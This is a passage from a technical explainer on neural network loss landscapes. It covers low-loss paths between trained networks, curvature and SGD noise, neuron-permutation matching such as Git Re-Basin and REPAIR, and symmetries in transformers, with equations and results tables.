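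In a real network, the search takes about as much computation as training the network once, and it can end with a poor route. Draxler and colleagues therefore took ten trained networks of each design and looked for detours. If the route from A to C is bad but the routes from A to B and from B to C are good, joining the good ones gives a route from A to C that is no higher than the higher of the two.

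The table shows average results for some of their designs. An untrained network has a loss of about 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

| Network | Data | Training loss at the ends | Highest training loss on the path | Test error at the ends | Highest test error on the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer network, 12 channels | CIFAR-10 | 0.543 | 0.638 | 21.4% | 23.6% |
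| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| DenseNet-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.0005 | 0.0026 | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| ResNet-56 | CIFAR-100 | 0.043 | 0.298 | 30.3% | 32.4% |
| DenseNet-100 | CIFAR-100 | 0.005 | 0.022 | 23.7% | 24.6% |

For ResNet-20, the loss rises by 0.016 along the path, less than 1 percent of an untrained network's loss. In ordinary training, ResNet-20's loss first fell below 0.032 at about epoch 104 of 136 (an epoch is one pass through the data). So even the worst network on the path fits the training data better than an ordinary run does during its first three quarters. The networks at the two ends are also different classifiers, since the sets of test images that any two of the ResNets or DenseNets got wrong overlapped by at most 70 percent.

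Whether these rises count as "essentially no barriers" depends on the comparison. They are tiny next to the loss of an untrained network, but even a rise that looks negligible on a plot could delay escape from a minimum where the loss is almost zero. In the approximation by Mori and colleagues, the escape time depends on the ratio of the loss at the top of the barrier to the loss at the minimum. With the exponent of 10.5 from the earlier example, the doubling for ResNet-20 would multiply the escape time by about 1,400, and the sevenfold rise for ResNet-56 would multiply it by about 700 million. These figures are only rough indications, because the approximation is for squared error, which these classifiers do not use, and the measured peaks are upper bounds.

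### Training a curve with one bend

Garipov and colleagues used a simpler search. They joined the trained networks $w_1$ and $w_2$ by two straight pieces that meet at a third point $\theta$:

$$\phi(t)=\begin{cases}(1-2t)\,w_1+2t\,\theta, & 0\le t\le\tfrac12\\[2pt](2-2t)\,\theta+(2t-1)\,w_2, & \tfrac12\le t\le 1\end{cases}$$

The search changes only $\theta$. At each step it picks a random $t$, computes the loss gradient of the network $\phi(t)$ on a batch of images, and moves $\theta$ to lower that loss. This reduces the average loss along the route. The route could still have a narrow peak in loss, so one must also check the loss along the finished route. Garipov and colleagues did this and found that training loss and test error were nearly constant along the route. A smooth curve with one adjustable point also worked.

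One bend is enough to join these classifiers, which is surprising because the best one-bend route on the ring lowers the peak only from 1 to about 0.17. Two straight pieces cannot follow a thin circle, so the low-loss region of a large classifier must be much roomier. Two searches between the same pair of VGG-16 networks also ended with different bends, which were 29.6 apart when the networks were 50 apart. Benton, Maddox and colleagues later found multi-dimensional regions of low loss that join many trained networks (*Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, 2021).

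The networks along the path make different predictions. Garipov and colleagues averaged the outputs of the first network with those of a network further along the path. Once the second network was about 40 percent of the way along, the pair was as accurate as the two endpoint networks averaged together. If the path merely rescaled the first network's weights, the outputs would stay the same and averaging them would not improve accuracy.

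Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, cast doubt on part of this evidence. They report that a bug in Garipov and colleagues' training script restricted the curves to networks that were already close together. They also ran Draxler and colleagues' code four times and got peak training losses between 0.5 and 1.5, far above the published average of 0.032. The detours may explain part of the gap, because they remove bad routes from the published averages but do not help a single search. Di Carlo and colleagues also got the chain method to work on another classifier, where they found paths with no rise in loss.

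Tian and colleagues found better paths with a new method, and their result is the best reason to believe such paths exist. They move one network toward the other in small steps, starting with the layers nearest the input. Blending unrelated weights makes them smaller on average, which hampers further training, so each step rescales the weights to their original spread. A little ordinary training then brings the loss back down before the next step. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the highest training loss along the path was 0.006. The method gave nearly the same result for different random starts and worked on several newer designs. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, published in October 2026, applies it to networks that do addition modulo 97.

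### Beyond classifiers

In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) extended the layer-by-layer method to a diffusion model that generates flower images and to NanoCLIP, a small model that matches photographs with captions. They changed the order in which the layers move and used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. The table compares the highest training loss on their paths with that on paths from the chain method.

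| Model | Chain method | Layer-by-layer method |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| NanoCLIP | 6.69 | 0.09 |

A failed search is poor evidence of a barrier. In the NanoCLIP experiment, anyone who had tried only the chain method would have concluded that a huge barrier separated the two networks, although a low-loss path connected them. Yao and colleagues checked 20 extra points between each pair of neighbouring networks on that path, and the highest loss rose by less than 5.3 percent. For the diffusion model, the search stopped slightly short of the second network, and the loss along a straight line across the remaining gap peaked at 0.038.

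Yao and colleagues generated 1,000 images from each of 41 points along the diffusion model's path and scored their quality with a standard measure. Quality was generally worse in the middle than at the ends, although the training loss was about the same throughout. This resembles what Gokhale had in mind, a path with level training loss that passes through worse models. But it is weak evidence for a semantic barrier, because the search aimed only for low training loss, and a different path might have kept the quality high.

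The training method also seems to affect how high the loss rises along paths between solutions. Yu and Morozov compared SGD with L-BFGS, which uses the full training set and an estimate of the curvature to choose each step. They trained four small networks on handwritten digits from 75 random starts per method and kept the 48 with the lowest training loss. They searched for paths between 300 random pairs of solutions by adding ten sine waves to the straight line and adjusting the waves' sizes. In three of the four networks, the loss peaked lower on paths between SGD solutions than on paths between L-BFGS solutions. The exception was an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input.

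Yu and Morozov define "barrier height" as the highest loss on the path, without subtracting the loss at the endpoints. Fully trained L-BFGS networks had lower training loss, so subtracting the endpoint loss would strengthen the contrast. But L-BFGS solutions were also further apart, and ten sine waves may be too few to route a long path around high-loss regions. Some of the difference could therefore come from the path search rather than the loss landscape.

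### How spare units open a path

Draxler and colleagues attribute the paths to spare capacity, and illustrate this with a small network that has none. Its two hidden units, A and B, have different roles, and both are needed to classify every input correctly. Swapping their roles gives another network with the same outputs, but on the way from one to the other the network has to misclassify at least one input, which creates a path barrier.

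A third unit, C, removes the barrier. While C's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can change freely, so C can copy B. B's outgoing weight then shifts gradually to C. Once B's outgoing weight reaches zero, B can copy A and take over A's outgoing weight in the same way. Finally, A copies C and takes over its outgoing weight. A and B have then swapped roles, and the network's outputs have stayed the same throughout.

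Gradient descent would not carry out this exchange by itself, just as it would not follow the level paths out of traps in small networks. Finding the sequence required knowing both ends in advance. The searches above have the same advantage because they start from two finished networks.

Most measurements show lower barriers in networks with spare capacity. Among the plain convolutional networks that Draxler and colleagues tested, wider and deeper ones had lower peaks in loss along the paths. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (Baturin, 2026) proves that path barriers shrink toward zero as width grows in a restricted class of networks with one hidden layer, but the theorem does not cover what training does.

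### Why a narrow passage repels a noisy run

Training runs settle in one region of a level path and stay there, although noise should gradually move them along it even without a gradient. Di Carlo and colleagues argue that rising curvature along the path keeps the runs in place.

Their simplest model is a valley with two weights:

$$V(x,y)=\tfrac12\,g(y)\,x^2$$

The floor of the valley lies at $x=0$, where the loss is zero for every $y$. The function $g(y)$ is the curvature across the valley, so a large $g$ means a narrow passage. With uniform noise at temperature $T$, a long run visits each point with a frequency proportional to $e^{-V/T}$. The chance of finding the run at a particular $y$, wherever it is in $x$, is then

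$$P(y)\;\propto\;\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}e^{-g(y)x^2/(2T)}\,dx=\sqrt{\frac{2\pi T}{g(y)}}\;\propto\;g(y)^{-1/2}$$

A run with only the weight $y$ would have the same distribution if its loss were an effective potential $V_{\text{eff}}$ with $e^{-V_{\text{eff}}/T}\propto g^{-1/2}$. Solving for the potential and taking its slope gives

$$V_{\text{eff}}(y)=\tfrac12\,T\ln g(y),\qquad \text{force}=-\frac{T}{2}\,\frac{g'(y)}{g(y)}$$

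The force pushes the run toward lower curvature, even though the valley floor is level. It arises because noise keeps the run slightly up one side or the other of the valley, where the loss has slope $\tfrac12g'(y)x^2$ in $y$. Replacing $x^2$ with its average, $T/g$, gives the same force. Since $x^2$ is never negative, any jitter across the valley pushes the run the same way, including the uneven noise of SGD.

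In one steep direction the effect is mild. Where the curvature is four times higher, the run spends half as much time. But the factors for different directions multiply. If the curvature is four times higher in 20 directions, the run is $2^{20}$ times less likely to be there, or about a million times. (The equations that Di Carlo and colleagues print leave out the ½, which would turn a million into a trillion. The direction of the force is unaffected.)

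The temperature cancels out of these odds, so less noise slows the run's wandering but does not change the share of time it spends in wide and narrow places. An ordinary loss barrier, by contrast, becomes exponentially harder to cross as the noise weakens. If the loss $L(y)$ varies along the floor, both loss and width affect where the run spends its time, and the chance of being at $y$ is proportional to $e^{-L(y)/T}g(y)^{-1/2}$. Strong noise can then keep a run in a wide place even when a narrower one nearby has a lower loss.

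### Networks placed on a path drift back

To see whether real networks behave like this, Di Carlo and colleagues trained several copies of Wide ResNet-16-4, a classifier with skip connections, on CIFAR-10 and joined pairs of them with the chain method. The loss along these paths was often lower than at the ends, but both the largest curvature and the sum of curvatures over all directions rose sharply away from the ends. On one path, they estimated much of the range of curvatures and found that all of it shifted upward.

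The path search itself might have caused the higher curvature, since lower loss or a lower learning rate can come with higher curvature. Di Carlo and colleagues report that the loss fell only between the first two points on the path and then stayed about constant, while the curvature kept rising. The learning rate does not appear to explain the rise either. The path search finished at a rate of 0.001, but the networks at the ends of the path had finished training at 0.00016, which would have allowed them to enter regions of even higher curvature.

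Next, they placed networks on a path and trained them with SGD, returning them to the nearest point on the path every 15 steps. The networks drifted back to the nearer end, and those that started farther from an end took longer. The drift builds up over several noisy steps, so returning the networks to the path after every step would have removed it. Close to the end, the networks even moved up a slight rise in loss. The drift was faster with small batches and large learning rates, as expected if noise causes it, and stronger still with momentum or Adam.

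The time to drift back grew roughly exponentially with batch size. The two-weight model predicts that it would grow only linearly if the loss were constant along the path, because the force is proportional to temperature, which is inversely proportional to batch size. The rise in loss near the end of the path may explain the difference, since moving uphill takes exponentially longer as the noise weakens. Di Carlo and colleagues did not test this explanation.

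Without regular returns to the path, ordinary SGD left it sideways and moved in other directions. The experiment therefore shows which way noise makes a network drift along the path, but not where an unrestricted run would go.

The paths may also be unusual, because a great many low-loss paths join any two of these networks and the chain method chooses one without regard to curvature. Di Carlo and colleagues found a similar rise in curvature on straight lines between related networks, which is some evidence that the rise is not peculiar to the chain method's paths. But nobody seems to have searched for the path with the lowest curvature. The networks at the ends of the paths are also a biased sample, since SGD tends to settle where the valley is wide.

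Even on these paths, "barrier" means something weaker than usual. Di Carlo and colleagues call the crossing "effectively forbidden", meaning that it is possible but extremely unlikely. The probability depends on how much the curvature rises and in how many directions. The factor of a million above is an example calculation, not a measurement.

### When a run's destination is settled

If finished runs stay in one region, training must determine which region earlier. Jonathan Frankle and colleagues measured when this happens in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019). They trained a network for $k$ epochs, made copies of it, and trained each copy to the end on the same data in a different random order. When $k$ was small, the finished copies had a high loss barrier on the straight line between them. Once $k$ was large enough, the barrier nearly vanished. Researchers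 usually take this as a sign that the copies have ended in the same basin.

In typical cases, the change comes around 10 percent of the way through training, according to Singh, Adilova and colleagues (2024) in *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*. They repeated the experiment with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and measured the error at points between the copies throughout training. Copies separated at the start had a wide region of high error between them from then on. When the copies were separated after an epoch or two, a lower ridge of error appeared within 10 to 20 further epochs and remained to the end. Copies separated at epoch 15 had only a small rise in error between them.

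Singh and colleagues also offer a formula for the height of the barrier. For two minima a distance $d$ apart, with curvature $h$ along the line between them, it gives

$$B_{\text{line}}\approx\tfrac18\,d^2h$$

at the halfway point. This helps explain why early splits lead to high barriers, since the copies then end up further apart. The estimates were roughly the right size for ResNet-20, but the formula assumes that the minima are close together and can be well off when they are not. In the untilted one-weight example, $(w^2-1)^2$, the minima are 2 apart with a curvature of 8, so the formula gives 4. The true barrier is 1.

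Frankle and colleagues' experiment cannot show how small a disturbance would be enough, because the different data orders keep disturbing the copies for the rest of training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training two copies of a network on the same data in the same order, with all other randomness fixed, and changing the weights of one copy once.

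Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a large barrier on the straight line between the finished ResNet-20 networks. The same change had much less effect when made just 0.5 percent of the way through training. By the halfway point, only very large changes, about 10 percent of the size of the starting weights, produced any barrier. A wider, shallower network and a slower initial rise in the learning rate made early training less sensitive to these changes, but even together they did not remove the barriers.

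Reordering the hidden units of one copy to match the other did not lower the barriers either. Kwok and colleagues take this as evidence that the two copies learned different functions, though a better matching method might lower the barriers. They also found that the internal signals of the two copies differed more when the disturbance came earlier or was larger.

Networks that have already learned one task are usually far less sensitive when trained on another, though language models were a partial exception. Kwok and colleagues took versions of the language model BERT from different points in its original training and trained them on new tasks. On two of the tasks, the version with the longest original training had the largest barriers. They suspect that this version had become too specialised to its original data, but did not establish the cause.

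A tiny chance difference early in training can therefore determine which region a run ends in. The copies in these experiments reach similar training and test performance, so a run loses little by ending in one region rather than another. Such a difference would matter for Gokhale's proposal if it led to a clearly worse algorithm, but there is no sign of that in these image classifiers.

Di Carlo and colleagues repeated the split-copies experiment and measured both loss and curvature along the straight line between the finished copies. The bump in loss shrank quickly as $k$ grew, while the bump in curvature persisted to larger $k$. They saw this with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and with ResNet-20 and ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100. They conclude that differences in loss determine the run's general region early in training and that curvature later helps confine the run to that region.

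The order of events is clear, but the relative strength of the two effects is not. Di Carlo and colleagues compare the highest and lowest values on the line for both loss and curvature, but doubling the loss and doubling the curvature do not affect a run equally. In the two-weight model, the effect of the loss depends on the size of the rise divided by the temperature, and the effect of curvature depends on how many directions become steeper. A proper comparison would require both numbers.

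Di Carlo and colleagues also suggest, but have not tested, that narrow passages may keep networks that do well on new data from drifting into solutions that only fit the training set. The same mechanism could also keep a network at a memorised solution if the valley is wider there.

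## Networks from different starting points once their neurons are matched

The low-loss paths between trained classifiers are curved, and the straight line between the same two networks usually crosses a high barrier. Part of that barrier comes from the order of the units in each layer rather than from what the networks have learned. A layer's units can be in any order without changing what the network computes, and two training runs almost never put similar units in the same positions. Neuron matching reorders one network's units to line up with the other's, which in some cases removes the straight-line barrier.

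### How a reordering creates a barrier

Take a network with one input, two hidden units and no added constants. The incoming weights are 1 and −1, and so are the outgoing weights. The output is

$$f(x)=\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x)=x$$

One unit handles positive inputs and the other handles negative ones. Swapping the units changes both pairs of weights from 1 and −1 to −1 and 1, and the output is still $x$. But halfway between the two settings every weight is zero, so the network outputs 0 for every input. If the swapped network has weight $\lambda$ in the average, the output is $(1-2\lambda)^2x$. If the target is $x$ and the squared inputs average 1, the loss is 0 at both ends and 1 in the middle. The straight-line barrier between the two networks is therefore 1, even though they compute the same function.

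The path barrier is lower, at 0.5 if positive and negative inputs are equally common. For the units to exchange roles, the first unit's incoming weight has to pass through zero, and at that point the other unit can handle only one sign of input. Adding a third, idle unit leaves the straight-line barrier at 1 but lowers the path barrier to zero, because the units can then exchange roles in the way Draxler and colleagues describe.

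A layer of $n$ units can be ordered in $n!$ ways, which is about 3.6 million for ten units and about $10^{1166}$ for 512. Multiplying the counts for each layer gives the total for the network. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, put this total at about $10^{55109}$ for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with 50 layers. Each ordering gives a copy of the same network, with the same loss and the same shape of loss surface around it, and which copy a training run reaches depends on chance.

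### The one-basin conjecture

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjectured that these reorderings explain nearly all straight-line barriers between trained networks. They propose that for networks above some width, SGD very probably ends in a set of solutions where, for any two, some reordering of one brings the straight-line barrier between them close to zero. Most solutions would then be reordered copies of points in a single basin.

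Entezari and colleagues could not search through every ordering of the neurons, so they tested the conjecture indirectly. They compared the barriers between independently trained networks with the barriers between random reorderings of one trained network, and found them similar across more than 3,000 networks. Ainsworth and colleagues point out that this is weaker support than it seems, because both comparisons would also show high barriers if independently trained networks sat in separate basins. Entezari and colleagues also proved a version of the conjecture, but only for a wide network with one hidden layer at its random initial weights.

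They also measured barriers without matching. In shallow networks, the barrier rose with width until the network was about wide enough to fit the training data, then fell. Depth had a much stronger effect. With one hidden layer of 1,024 units, the barrier was 0.02 for handwritten digits and 0.49 for CIFAR-10. With VGG-16, it was 0.90 for both, which is the error rate of random guessing among ten classes, so the barrier had little room to rise further. Making VGG-16 wider did not lower the barrier over the range they tried.

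### Matching units by their weights

The fastest of the three methods in *Git Re-Basin* looks for the reordering $\pi$ of network B that brings its weights closest to those of network A. Reordering does not change the total size of the weights, so this is the same as maximising a sum of products:

$$\min_\pi\|\theta_A-\pi(\theta_B)\|^2\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\max_\pi\;\theta_A\cdot\pi(\theta_B)$$

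The search works on one layer at a time:

1. Pick a hidden layer at random.
2. Score every pairing of a unit in A with a unit in B. Multiply their corresponding incoming and outgoing weights and add up the products, using the current order of the layers on either side.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score and reorder B's layer to fit. Fast exact algorithms exist for this step.
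4. Do the same for the other layers, and keep going round until no order changes.

In the swap example, A's first unit has weights 1 and 1. It scores −2 with B's first unit, whose weights are −1 and −1, and 2 with B's second. Swapping B's units gives a total score of 4, while leaving them in place gives −4. After the swap, B is identical to A, so there is no longer a barrier between them.

The total score never falls, so the search always stops, though not necessarily at the best order. With more than one hidden layer, finding the best order is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it quickly in every case. But when Ainsworth and colleagues tested the search on a randomly shuffled network, where the correct order was known, it recovered that order exactly in three or four rounds. The search needs no training data and took 33 seconds for ResNet-50.

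Repeating the matching matters a great deal. After one round of matching, averaging the weights of two ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, gave a network that classified about 7 percent of photographs correctly. Repeating the rounds until the order of the neurons stopped changing raised this to 51 percent.

The other two methods use data. Activation matching pairs units that respond similarly to the same inputs, and a learned version adjusts the pairing to lower the loss of the network formed by averaging the two sets of weights. The learned version gave the best results by a fairly small margin, but it required much more computation.

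All three methods removed the barrier between networks with three hidden layers of 512 units trained on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a barrier remained after weight matching for ResNet-20 and VGG-16 at their ordinary width, but it shrank as the networks grew wider and reached zero for very wide ResNets. According to Ito and colleagues, weight matching needs about 32 times the usual width for ResNet-20 and 4 times for VGG-16. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, weight matching cut the barrier by 67 percent.

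### Repairing collapsed signals

In the ResNets that reached zero, Ainsworth and colleagues had replaced batch normalisation, the standard way of keeping signals at a steady size inside such networks, with layer normalisation. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) explain in *REPAIR* why this made a difference.

Matched units are similar but not identical. Suppose that the signals $X_1$ and $X_2$ of two matched units have the same variance and a correlation of $\rho$. In the first layer, the halfway blend averages them, and the variance of the average is

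$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\frac{X_1+X_2}{2}\Big)=\frac{1+\rho}{2}\,\operatorname{Var}(X_1)$$

Jordan and colleagues found that $\rho$ is typically about 0.4, so the blend keeps 70 percent of the variance. If every layer lost the same share, only about 3 percent would be left after ten layers. In a blended network with 35 layers, the signals in the last few were nearly constant, so the output hardly varied with the input.

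Layer normalisation corrects much of the shrinkage because it rescales the signals for each input. After training, batch normalisation rescales by fixed amounts recorded from the original networks, and these amounts are wrong for the blended network. The repair is to run about 5,000 training examples through the blended network, then scale and shift each unit so that its average and spread match a blend of that unit's averages and spreads in the two originals.

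| Network | Data | Halfway accuracy, matched only | Matched and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 66.0% | 94.1% |
| ResNet-20, 8× width, batch normalisation | CIFAR-10 | 32.3% | 94.4% |
| ResNet-20, 8× width, layer normalisation | CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 93.2% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | under 1% | 56.5% |
| ResNet-50, 2× width | ImageNet | under 1% | 64.2% |

The repaired ResNet-18 is within 1.5 points of the original networks. On ImageNet the gap is still 20 points at ordinary width and 13 at double width.

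Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that a repaired network is no longer a strict blend of the two originals. The repair leaves the original networks unchanged but alters the blends between them, so the repaired networks lie along a curve instead of a straight line. Their high accuracy is therefore evidence of a low path barrier, as are the curved paths found by other searches. The conjecture is about straight lines, and the repair does not lower the straight-line barrier.

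### Where the one-basin picture fails

At ordinary widths, barriers usually remain after weight matching. Kiss and colleagues reported in November 2026 that they are still large for ResNet-20 at one and two times its usual width. Barriers are worse on harder data. For pairs of ResNets on CIFAR-100, *C²M³* (2024) reports loss barriers of about 7 to 8.4 without matching and 0.9 to 1.5 with it, using two different matching methods. An untrained network has a loss of about 4.6, so matching turns a blend that is worse than an untrained network into a fairly poor classifier. These networks were also wide, at eight times the usual width according to *Model Merging* (2026), which repeats the matched figures.

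None of this refutes the conjecture, because the search might have missed a better order. Ainsworth and colleagues consider the conjecture essentially impossible to disprove for networks of realistic width, since there are so many possible orders.

In a tiny network, though, one can try every order. Ainsworth and colleagues built two networks that label a point as positive if its first coordinate is below zero and its second is above zero. Each has two hidden layers of two units. One network checks the second coordinate in its first layer and the first coordinate in its second layer, and the other does the reverse. Both classify every point correctly, and their outputs are identical. But in the halfway blend all the weights on the inputs cancel, so it labels every point negative and gets a quarter of them wrong. The other three orders also leave a barrier on the line between the networks,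 because reordering only moves units within a layer, and these networks differ in which layer checks which coordinate.

This pair of networks has a barrier between two internal procedures, which is close to what Gokhale had in mind, except that neither procedure is better than the other. The networks are also hand-built. Ainsworth and colleagues take them as a sign that SGD favours solutions that happen to be easy to connect, but they do not know why.

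Reordering also cannot undo differences in scale. The earlier network that outputs $a\times b\times x$ computes the same function at $(1,1)$ and $(100,\,0.01)$, and with one unit per layer there is nothing to reorder. Halfway between these settings the weights are 50.5 and 0.505, and the output is about $25.5x$. If the target is $x$ and the squared inputs average 1, the loss there is about 600. Replacing 100 with a larger number, and 0.01 with its reciprocal, raises the barrier on the straight line without limit. The path barrier is still zero, because the level curve $ab=1$ joins the two settings. Entezari and colleagues left such cases aside because SGD tends to keep the weights of neighbouring layers balanced. That is reasonable for networks trained in the same way, but it is another way in which the conjecture depends on the training method.

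The evidence so far concerns pairs of networks, but a single basin requires more. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, separate two claims. The weak claim is that any two networks can be matched, with a different reordering for each pair. The strong claim is that each network has one reordering that works for all pairs at once. If networks B and C have each been matched to A, there may still be a high barrier between B and C under the weak claim. Only the strong claim would put all three in one convex region.

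Sharma and colleagues found that earlier work offered little evidence for the strong claim. In their own experiments with three networks, barriers shrank as width grew, and they conjecture that the strong claim holds for wide enough networks. They also found that the reordering that matches two finished networks can match their partly trained versions through most of training, lowering the barriers between them. This helps explain why Ainsworth and colleagues could not match networks early in training. A suitable order may already exist then, but weight matching relies on large weights, which develop later.

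### Wide networks that blend without matching

Ito and colleagues blended very wide networks without matching their neurons. Their results cast doubt on the usual explanation for the role of width, which was that wider layers offer more neuron orders to choose from, so a good one is more likely to exist. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the halfway blend lost.

| Network | Images | Width | Loss of accuracy, no matching | Loss of accuracy, weight matching |
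|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | handwritten digits | 16× | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Plain network | clothing | 16× | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | 16× | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 32× | 2.7 | 5.1 |

The table shows that matching is unnecessary for these networks, but it does not establish that matching is harmful, because each figure is an average over only three pairs, with a wide spread. Shuffling the units at random before blending also made little difference.

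The swap example shows how this is possible if the network has four hidden units instead of two. Network A computes $x$ with its first two units and leaves the others at zero, while network B computes $x$ with its last two. In the halfway blend, every incoming and outgoing weight is half its original size, so each pair of units contributes $\tfrac14x$ and the output is $\tfrac12x$. Nothing cancels because the two networks use different units, so doubling the output gives $x$.

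Something similar happens in deep networks if two conditions hold. One network's weights must give almost no response to the other network's signals, and the fixed function in each unit must treat the two sets of signals as if they simply added up. In the second layer of a halfway blend, the sum before that function is then

$$\frac{W_a+W_b}{2}\cdot\frac{z_a+z_b}{2}=\frac14\big(W_az_a+W_bz_b\big)$$

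where $z_a$ and $z_b$ are the two networks' signals from the first layer and $W_a$ and $W_b$ are their second-layer weights. The cross terms $W_az_b$ and $W_bz_a$ have dropped out. After $L$ layers, the output is the sum of the two networks' outputs divided by $2^L$. For a network with four layers, that is one eighth of their average.

Shrinking all the outputs by the same factor does not change which class scores highest, so accuracy stays the same. The network's loss rises, however, because its confidence is now too low. Ito and colleagues correct this by multiplying the outputs by a single number, chosen using a fifth of the test images. With this correction, the loss barriers for unmatched networks range from 0.01 to 0.09. Without it, the loss of the blend stays well above that of the originals. In the four-unit example, the uncorrected barrier is 0.25.

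Width helps because a wide network uses only a small share of its units strongly, and these units seldom coincide between two independent runs. This requires weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights toward zero during training. When Ito and colleagues reduced it from 0.003 to 0.0001, large barriers returned for VGG-11 and ResNet-20 at widths where blending the networks had worked with the stronger decay.

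### Two networks side by side

A good blend can therefore arise in two ways. Weight matching lines up units that have similar functions, so the blend averages two versions of one network. In a very wide network, the blend instead contains both original networks at reduced strength and acts like an ensemble, which averages the outputs of the two models.

The two mechanisms require opposite reorderings of the neurons. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai, 2026) chooses the order that makes each network respond as little as possible to the other's signals, which keeps their signals separate. The table gives the accuracy of halfway blends, using the better of the method's two variants.

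| Network | Data | Original networks | No matching | Weight matching | Keeping the networks apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, 1× width | CIFAR-10 | 86.7% | 60.9% | 80.4% | 87.1% |
| ResNet-20, 16× width | CIFAR-10 | 91.9% | 82.8% | 85.3% | 92.0% |
| VGG-11, 2× width | CIFAR-100 | 65.6% | 37.9% | 54.2% | 65.0% |
| ResNet-20, 32× width | CIFAR-100 | 74.5% | 61.4% | 61.4% | 73.2% |

The first row is the most striking, because VGG-11 has its ordinary width there. Someone who had tried only weight matching would have reported a barrier of 6 points that a different order removes. That is a good reason to distrust the other barriers that survive weight matching at ordinary width, although nobody has shown that all of them would disappear. (The corresponding loss barrier disappears only after the outputs have been rescaled.)

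The method can also combine networks trained on different tasks. The researchers joined a network trained on handwritten digits with one trained on pictures of clothing. They also joined two ResNet-20s, 16 times the usual width, that had each learned five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Here they added the weights instead of averaging them, which keeps the outputs from shrinking. The combined ResNet-20 reached 83.3 percent accuracy on all ten classes, using five shared output labels, against 79.5 percent for an ensemble of the two originals. Weight matching did worse in these tests than no matching.

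This undermines one reading of the conjecture, because successful blending does not show that two networks have learned the same thing if it also works for a network that recognises digits and one that recognises clothing. The geometric claim has better support. In the experiments on a single dataset, the loss stayed low throughout the triangle formed by the two networks and the sum of their weights, after the outputs were rescaled at each point. The networks share a low-loss region in that sense, but the region has room for both because of spare capacity, and they need not be near-copies of each other.

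Even networks matched by their weights keep some differences. Kiss and colleagues took matched ResNet-20s of 16 times the usual width and moved one network a tenth of the way toward its partner, which would have changed nothing if the two were identical. Accuracy rose by 0.18 points on average, whereas a move toward a random point at the same distance had no such effect.

### Transformers

Transformers have more ways to rearrange their weights without changing their outputs, and reordering units covers only some of them. All the layers of a transformer read from and add to a shared list of numbers, called the residual stream. One can treat this list as a vector, rotate it, and adjust the weights of every layer to compensate. This leaves the outputs unchanged because the only other operation on the vector is a normalisation step that depends on its length, which a rotation preserves. (The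 more common layer normalisation can be rewritten in this form.) Attention, which combines information from different positions in a text or image, uses several parallel "heads", which can also be reordered. Within a head, only certain products of weight matrices affect the result, so the individual matrices can differ a great deal between equivalent models.

Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, matched pairs of small transformers in a way that accounts for all of these. They used weight matching to find an initial alignment, then trained the reorderings and the rotation to lower the loss of blends of the two networks near the halfway point. The table shows the straight-line barriers in test loss.

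| Method | Image transformer, CIFAR-10 | Image transformer, CIFAR-100 | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Trained, reordering only in the residual stream | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Trained, with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The zero barriers for image transformers are strong evidence, because the training cannot add new knowledge. It only rearranges the second network's weights, without changing the network's outputs. It also barely changed the reorderings that weight matching had already found. Nearly all the improvement came from small corrections to the rotation.

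The language model still has a substantial barrier. Its loss rises by 0.41, which means that the geometric mean of the probability it gives to the correct next token falls by about a third. The models are also small, with six layers each. Judging by their layer sizes, the image transformers have roughly 3 million weights and the language models roughly 45 million, most of them in the token embedding table.

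Mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many parallel sub-networks, have an additional symmetry: reordering the sub-networks leaves the model's output unchanged if the router's weights are reordered to match. With eight sub-networks in a layer, this multiplies the number of equivalent arrangements of the units inside them by 40,320. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) describes the symmetries of these models, and of transformers in general, as relatively underexplored.

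Blending works well for large models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. These models share most of their training, like the copies of a classifier that separate late and have almost no barrier between them. Models pretrained separately lack this shared training. According to the summary of the field in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026), straight-line connectivity typically fails for raw weights but often appears once one allows for symmetries. But the November 2026 method that keeps networks apart has so far been tried only on image classifiers, with language listed as future work. Models of 45 million weights had a barrier of 0.41 between them, so there is little reason to expect no barrier between separately pretrained models with billions.

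### What a removed barrier says about traps

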